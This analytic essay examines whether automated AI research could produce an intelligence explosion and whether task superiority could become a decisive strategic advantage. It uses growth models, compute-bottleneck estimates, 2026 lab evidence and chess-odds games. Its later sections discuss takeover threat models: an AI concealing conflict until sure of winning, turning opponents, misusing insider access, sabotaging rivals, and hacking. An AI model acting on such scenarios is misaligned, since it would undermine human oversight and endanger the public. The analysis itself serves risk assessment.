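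Other definitions of automated research differ on cost. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes systems that could replace any remote research worker at the leading AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) requires AI to make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A system that matched the researchers' work but cost a hundred times their salaries would fail this test. Even a system that passed might not replace anyone, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

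The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is about as ambiguous as "superintelligence". According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no humans. This invites another equivocation, because engineers' use of AI to write code shows that some feedback exists, but runaway growth needs strong feedback. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of computers.

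### A model of automated research

A simple model shows what decides this. Let *R* be all the AI research done so far, and let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of computers can do in a month. The two are related by

*A* = *R*^*r*

where *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If AI does all the research, then research accumulates at the rate *A*, so

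d*R*/d*t* = *R*^*r*.

After *R* has doubled, research goes 2^*r* times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much new research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the last, or about 87 percent as long if *r* is 1.2 and 115 percent if *r* is 0.8. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
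|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, about 7.7 years when *r* is 1.2. People call this runaway growth an intelligence explosion.

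Growth cannot continue to infinity, because a fixed set of computers can do only so much, however good the software. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. As software approaches such limits, additional research improves it less and less, so *r* falls, reaching zero at the limit. The curve then bends into an S shape, as Genewein and colleagues expect of growth in any finite system. They add that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

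Eth and Davidson see no good reason to place the limit just above the human level. Humans are probably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent species possible. The first systems to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. These are reasons to expect some room for growth, but we can't infer from them how much.

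### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't justified their assumptions about growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He points to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. By 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

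This is good evidence of diminishing returns, but diminishing returns are compatible with runaway growth. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years, while research increased 18-fold, or only about four doublings. So *r* for chips was roughly 5, far above 1. Progress didn't run away because better chips didn't do the research, so companies had to hire more people to keep up the pace. AI research would be different if the AI it produced could do the research.

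Eth and Davidson illustrate the point with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. One system starts work, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two systems on the same computers. In one version, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. In the other, each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last (2, 3, 4.5). Research still gets harder, but progress speeds up, with doublings taking 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Thorstad therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find at a rate high enough to slow progress.

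Eth and Davidson rely heavily on the research institute Epoch AI for evidence about that rate. Epoch's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats software research as arguably the closest proxy for AI development. Epoch's central estimates of *r* vary widely by field.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
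| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their figure to a best guess of about 1 to 4 because the estimates leave out some kinds of progress, such as new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in all these fields had growing computing power, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth. These adjustments are reasonable guesses rather than measurements, and the final range includes both runaway growth and growth that fizzles out.

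The estimates also come from fields where people did the research and the number of researchers grew fairly gradually. If AI multiplied the research workforce by a thousand within a year, the relation between effort and progress might be quite different. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption, which seems fair.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

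AI researchers learn a lot by training models and seeing what happens. If a company had 10,000 times as many researchers but no more computers, most of them might have to wait to use one. How much they could still achieve depends on how easily research labour and computing power can replace each other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its ratio of computing to labour by 2 percent.

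A standard formula shows why this matters. Suppose that research output is

*Q* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ),

where *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, human or artificial. Both start at 1, and *K* then stays the same.

| σ | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 100 | no limit |
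| 2 | 2,550 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing are complements, and a shortage of computers puts a ceiling on research, just as a very fast thinker is limited by having to wait for experiments. When σ is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for almost any shortage. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, from 16 at 0.8 to 512 at 0.9.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that computing and labour substitute for each other easily in their baseline model, but are complements in a second model, in which useful experiments must grow with the size of the newest systems. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

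The two models differ on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments that once required a data centre. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if only experiments as large as the newest systems are informative, better software improves the experiments researchers can run without increasing their number.

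Some evidence suggests that the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the model. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that better algorithms improved training efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme case, ability depends on whichever is lower, the quality of the algorithms or the computing power available to use them. AI researchers might then invent excellent algorithms that nobody had enough computers to run. But Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their companies were building large models. With a fixed supply of computers, they might look for a different kind.

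Training also takes time, often several months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson think this is more likely to delay an explosion than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 10 to build a better system and a factor of 3 to shorten the training.

Computing power would not stay fixed either, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop.

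### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a high value of *r* and change little else in their argument. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that their argument applies even if progress in AI methods speeds up arbitrarily, because benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use. On this view, a company's software could improve a thousandfold while hospitals and ministries operated much as before.

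Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more research means faster progress. The number of papers on machine learning has doubled in less than two years, but AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Millions of AI researchers could make this worse, especially if they were copies of one model and favored the same ideas. But a company could also assign a thousand copies to spend a year on unfashionable ideas, which few human researchers would do because it could hurt their careers.

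The AI Futures Project agrees that AI research could get stuck in this way. In response to the argument about slow adoption, it says that AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and can try their newest models immediately. This is a strong reply for research inside a company, but it doesn't establish that the results would spread quickly outside. The Project does expect superintelligent systems to help them spread by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

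Narayanan and Kapoor predict that automation in AI research will increase gradually, without a single moment when AI achieves self-improvement. The Project accepts this, because a smooth curve can still become extremely steep. Gradual change therefore doesn't settle the dispute, since the growth rate changes just as smoothly when *r* is 1.2 as when it is 0.8.

Other outside limits affect the supply of computers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such cancellations could also slow research within the companies if computing power turns out to be a bottleneck.

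### What AI did in AI research in 2026

Most of the evidence about AI's role in research comes from companies that sell AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

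Anthropic also found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two results are compatible, because if Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude may also have helped with the other 74 percent, but the index doesn't measure how much time this saved.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This claim is much weaker than the AI Futures Project's milestones require, since a system that needs well-defined tasks doesn't make anyone obsolete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful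 tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

OpenAI's researchers seem to find such help valuable. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But spending measures use, and researchers can use a tool heavily without making discoveries faster. The same caution applies to a figure from Anthropic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *When AI builds itself* found that each of the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

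The evidence on research judgement is less clear. In Anthropic's April comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the judgement that separates an AI researcher from an automated coder. Two case studies can't show how often this happens, and newer models may do better.

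In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made 82 successive improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a version that already had most of these improvements and let each spend up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. METR very roughly estimated that each further 1 percent of speed took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

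Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents of this kind to robots that help pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches will clear them quickly and then stop being useful. A company that bought one might see its harvest suddenly rise and expect the rise to continue. That would require each new robot to reach higher than the last, and the early harvest isn't good evidence that new robots will.

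### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine such evidence into one condition. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if

(return to research) × (effect of ability on research) × (effect of software on ability) > 1.

The return to research is essentially *r*. In the simple model, only *r* mattered, because AI did all the research and a 1 percent improvement in software raised the amount of research by 1 percent. As long as people still do much of the work, the same improvement raises the amount of research by less than 1 percent.

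They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of software on ability is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must make research at least 15 percent more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

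The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

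This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting all kinds of improvement, grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return is about 2.1 and the required gain falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent per point, so the engineers' 9 percent would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold lately, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months.

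In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose", and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing what companies should measure than for ruling anything out.

Watching the speed of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over successive generations of AI. An epidemic can pass this threshold while cases are still few, and AI research could pass it before anyone noticed an acceleration. The absence of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the number is below 1. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the number is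 above 1, because the progress might come from buying more computers.

### How much growth the argument for catastrophe needs

Arguments for catastrophe don't depend on unlimited or even accelerating growth. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is only 0.7 and software's first doubling after AI fully automates the research takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer, so the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although growth fizzles, software still becomes about 30 times as good in less than a year. If the index kept rising with software at its recent rate, this improvement would add about 22 points, more than the 16 that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8.

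Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would pack more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would pack in more than ten. Both are guesses about a finite burst of progress. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing, which combines better software with more and better hardware, has recently grown tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and ten years is ten billionfold. Even the thousandfold increase may be frightening, and a defender who claims only that much has much less to prove than one who claims that growth has no limit.

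These arguments therefore require less than the open-ended growth in the strong sense of "superintelligence". They need AI to surpass the best human teams by a large enough margin, at abilities that matter for gaining power, before people can respond. If the same thirtyfold improvement took 30 years, governments and companies would have far more time to build defences. Anthropic adds that, whatever the size of the improvement, people may find it harder to keep control if AI systems build their own successors, so methods for securing and monitoring those systems become more important.

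The growth also has to reach the right abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so they could accelerate without the broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it to favour software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Hacking fits that description fairly well, because a computer can check whether a program has broken into a system. Persuading officials and planning a campaign over several years do not, since the results arrive late and nobody can rerun them. An explosion in AI research might therefore make AI systems superb at hacking long before they were superb at strategy.

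## From task superiority to decisive advantage

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination". Whether someone has one depends on what everyone else can do. A company with the only AI that can break into any computer network might have a decisive advantage. If ten rivals then released equally good systems, the company would lose that advantage, although its own system would score the same as before on every test. A task-based definition compares a system with people, so even a system that far outperforms the best human teams may be no better than other AI systems.

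Four linking premises lead from superiority at tasks to a catastrophe of this kind:

- the system's skills convert into resources, such as money, computers, weapons and human helpers;
- rivals lack comparable systems;
- defenders can't respond in time;
- the system, or whoever owns it, uses the lead.

The first three premises are enough to establish a decisive strategic advantage, because Bostrom's term describes what the holder could do. The fourth premise is about what the holder does with that advantage.

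### Who would hold the advantage

Stories about AI takeover usually feature one system that acts against its owner's wishes. A firm or a state could also dominate the world with a system that does exactly as it is told. Better methods for making AI obedient reduce the risk of a system defying its owner, but they may increase the risk of an owner gaining such dominance.

AI systems as a group could also hold the decisive advantage. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". He thinks this is a better model than a single AI that outthinks the world.

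| Holder | Does the system obey its owner? | Must rivals lack comparable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system | no | yes, unless the rival systems help it |
| One firm or state | yes | yes |
| AI systems as a group | not necessarily | no |

People could lose control to a group of AI systems even if no member dominated the others. But Bostrom's definition fits such a group only if its members act together, and competing firms have no common plan. Evidence that AI will run most of the economy is therefore not yet evidence that one AI will dominate the world. Someone who moves from the first claim to the second without further argument has changed the holder of the advantage from a group to a single AI, even if "superintelligence" means the same thing in both claims.

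### Intelligence, authority and access

Patel's essay began with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel realised that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. Patel thinks their power comes from the authority and trust that make large numbers of people cooperate with them.

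He accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. He doubts only that training AI to do valuable tasks such as coding brings it much closer to power. One reader replied that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social sense, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. That is possible, but supporting the claim requires evidence about social skill as well as physics and coding.

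Katja Grace made a fuller case in 2022, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she attributes people's power mostly to inherited knowledge and tools, and she adds institutions, such as banks, that let strangers coordinate. She thinks that even within one society, geniuses live much like everyone else.

We therefore shouldn't expect a system somewhat smarter than any person to match what a society can do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself is comparing it with one person, when the right baseline is about a hundred thousand.

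Grace allows an exception in a footnote. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, human society can't solve it either, so an AI only a little better than the best mathematician would surpass everyone together. How much power an AI gains from greater skill therefore depends on the kind of work. Building a new weapon seems closer to the Manhattan Project. Finding a flaw in widely used software may be closer to the mathematical problem, since a single insight could give access to millions of computers.

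An AI can probably read most of what people have learned, and Grace guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at using this knowledge and at coordinating. But a person's power also depends on having a job, owning property, voting and being listened to, and people may withhold all of these from AI. If an AI's wages go to its owner, its economic success makes the owner richer. Employers may also prefer people for sensitive work because they can't predict what an AI will do.

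The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive adopters to determine how fast AI spreads, and considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. This is good evidence that people will give AI access, but using AI is different from giving it authority, because an official who asks a chatbot for a tariff formula can still ignore the answer.

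Grace's direct evidence that intelligence isn't an overwhelming advantage is weaker. She notes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. But an IQ of 130 is only two standard deviations above the mean, while the AI Futures Project's ASI would be more than nine above the median in some jobs. Nobody knows whether the relation between intelligence and income holds that far out.

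Her argument about corporations is harder to answer. Companies pursue goals, can do far more than any individual, seek power, and don't share all of humanity's values. Replacing "AI" with "corporation" in the argument for catastrophe would therefore imply that companies will take over the world. Perhaps they haven't because they consist of people, who can restrain them. But then the original argument has to include the premise that AI systems lack such restraints.

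In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. One promising change is to base the argument on a vast amount of cognitive work rather than on a single genius. Grace herself thinks that AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. The disagreement is then about how much cognitive work AI systems will do and for whom.

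### The reply from human history

Defenders of the argument often reply that humans came to dominate other animals through cognition. Humans have poor claws and thin skin, so an observer comparing species by their physical weapons would have expected lions to dominate. Intelligent animals also invented the guns and money that may now seem more powerful than intelligence. On this view, the incomes of clever people are weak evidence of how much power intelligence can give, because humans differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between a human and a mouse.

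Sceptics reply that humans became dominant collectively and slowly. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and has farmed for about 12,000 years, so for some 96 percent of its history it had human brains but no farms, cities or writing. Cognition was necessary, but it produced dominance only after thousands of generations had added to what people knew.

AI might shorten this process greatly, because it starts with the accumulated knowledge and can copy itself. However, humans also had unusually easy opponents. Lions couldn't work out what humans were planning or organize against them, whereas governments can watch AI companies and cut off their electricity. Human history is therefore stronger evidence that skill converts into resources than that defenders can't respond.

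### Chess with missing pieces

Chess games played "at odds", in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, show how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, uses such games to test a claim by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an AGI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that one can't expect to beat a superior opponent.

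The Elo formula gives titotal, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, about one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish 14 with equal pieces. Removing some of Stockfish's pieces improved those odds.

| Stockfish starts without | titotal's result |
|---|---|
| a queen | lost only one game in ten |
| two bishops | won two games of four |
| a rook | won about one game in fifty |
| a knight | lost every game |

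The winning method was to avoid large mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible, because an extra queen matters more when few other pieces are left. titotal concludes that no level of intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources.

Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every move as losing and doesn't favor one that would fool a beginner. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the alternative, which is to exploit the opponent's mistakes. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited but only breaks even on average. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. But if the opponent notices and switches to scissors, always playing paper loses every game.

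Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learns by self-play, are trained to take this kind of risk when they start with missing pieces. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. Their results against strong players are very different from titotal's.

| Date | Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, before the special training | a knight | David Navara, grandmaster | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
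| 2024 | a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| December 2024 | a knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
| January 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 1 win, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| January 2025 | a knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8.5 points to 0.5 |
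| November 2025 | a rook | masters and strong amateurs, average rating 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

The scores against Navara and Liang come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), and those against Lenderman come from its *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Blass (2025) quotes Kaufman's account of the Benjamin match in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. According to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players, lost a fast match at knight odds 14–2 and then one at rook odds 9.5–4.5. Much of this evidence comes from the people who build and run the program, and many of the games were informal, though most of them are available online.

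Navara and Liang had almost the same rating and played nine months apart against a program that started each game without a knight. Navara won clearly and Liang lost just as clearly, mainly because the program had learned to play with a knight missing. A safety margin measured against today's AI could shrink in the same way, without the AI gaining any resources.

More search time didn't always help the program. Kaufman (2025) explains in the same discussion as Blass that a deeper search rates every move as losing, so the program chooses the moves that would hold out longest against a perfect opponent. He therefore limited it to about a second a move at knight odds. The program made up for the missing piece partly by predicting human mistakes, a skill that ordinary chess ratings don't measure.

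The humans did much better against Leela when they had more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares games at rook odds, in which Leela starts without one of its rooks. In blitz, where players have only a few minutes, Leela performed like a player rated 2,909, above any human champion's usual rating. When the humans had 90 minutes, it performed like one rated 2,321, about 600 points lower. Even then, nobody beat Leela with a move accuracy below 97 percent, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish.

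Leela still couldn't overcome some handicaps. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight, so the world's best players should win with either. In March 2026 he offered $300 to the first strong player to win a series of blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20 to 14.

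So titotal was right that enough resources can beat superior skill, but an amateur's games against an unprepared engine made the necessary amount look too small for fast games against a prepared one. Nobody can convert these handicaps into armies or data centres, and the analogy also fails in ways that favour each side:

- A chess program can't persuade the other side's pieces to defect or invent a new weapon. An AI in the real world might do both, and could keep its plans secret.
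- Chess players know when the game has started. Some of titotal's readers objected that a capable AI would conceal the conflict until it was sure of winning.
- The real imbalance could be far greater than a queen. An AI that people caught early would face the world's armed forces while depending on people for its electricity and computers.
- Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers adjusted them along the way. An AI that tried to seize power might get only one attempt.

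### How large the leads are

The premise about rivals is easier to check. Epoch AI found that the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. It also found that open models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months.

The number of changes shows that no developer stayed in front for long, but it doesn't measure the size of a lead, because two developers could swap places often while being almost equal. The four-month lag of open models is a better guide. The second-best developer is presumably no further behind than the open models, so it probably trails the leader by four months or less. These figures don't show how far ahead a company might be with models it hasn't released, or whether it has a larger lead in one dangerous skill.

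How much four months matters depends on the speed of growth. If ability doubles every *T* months, a lead of four months is worth a factor of

2^(4/*T*).

| Ability doubles every | A four-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

If "ability" means how much research AI can do with a given number of computers, a rival could cancel a twofold lead by using twice as many computers. A large company or an alliance of smaller ones might manage that. A sixteenfold lead would require sixteen times as many, which would be much harder to find. The same lead in months can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on how fast ability grows, so the premise about rivals depends partly on the premise about growth.

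The lead also changes if growth speeds up or slows down. In Eth and Davidson's example of growth that fizzles out, software first doubles in a month and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months behind. When the rival starts, the leader's software is about 7.5 times as good. Four months later the lead is less than threefold, and after another four months it is about twofold. The leader therefore has only a short time to turn its advantage into something lasting. If each doubling is faster than the last, the lead grows instead.

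This calculation assumes that neither side interferes with the other. A rival might catch up faster by stealing the leader's model or hiring its researchers. The leader might stay ahead by using its AI to sabotage the rival, which could turn a small lead in ability into a large lead in power.

### Whether defenders can respond

Defenders can also use AI. If a company lets the maintainers of important software use its best model first, they have about four months to repair flaws before anyone can download an equally good model to attack with. That may be enough time to write the repairs, but hospitals and power stations also have to install them, and faster AI helps less with installation.

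The time defenders have to respond depends on how the AI tries to take power. An AI that relied on hacking might act within minutes, but people could reverse some of the damage by disconnecting machines and restoring copies. An AI that needed new weapons would have to obtain materials and factories, which takes longer and is easier to notice. A fast and lasting takeover would have to avoid both problems.

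The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would stop a hostile superintelligence. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who says that a good password stops every attacker except Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which nothing can stop. The Project puts a hostile superintelligence in the same category as Mossad, and would rather make sure that a superintelligence never wants to attack.

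The comparison assumes part of what defenders of the argument have to show. Mossad is dangerous because it has a state's money, equipment and agents as well as talented people. But the Project makes a good point about disloyal staff. Intelligence services worry about employees who secretly work for the other side because those employees already have access. An AI that a company has connected to its systems is in a similar position and would have less need to break in.

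### Whether anyone would use the lead

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it didn't try to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, so its advantage may never have been decisive. Still, the example shows that whoever has a large lead in a powerful weapon won't necessarily try to dominate others.

Grace gives a reason why many AI systems wouldn't try either. Taking over the universe would help with almost any goal, including her own goal of finding good romance, if it took no effort, but it is so difficult that hardly anyone considers it. Likewise, an AI that wants to increase Amazon's market share might do best by selling things. One could reply that a takeover could be much easier for a superintelligence than for a person. Grace agrees that it would probably be easier, but thinks how much easier is an empirical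 question. Her objection is weakest for a system that already meets the first three premises, because a decisive advantage makes domination easy.

An obedient system leaves the decision to its owner. The AI Impacts blog summarises an argument that people who broadly agree about what is good in the present world might, with much more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. It also gives the objection that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. One possible difference is that AI could let a ruler act with the agreement of far fewer people. A ruler who wants to misuse an army needs soldiers and officials to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse, but AI systems might be able to do their work.
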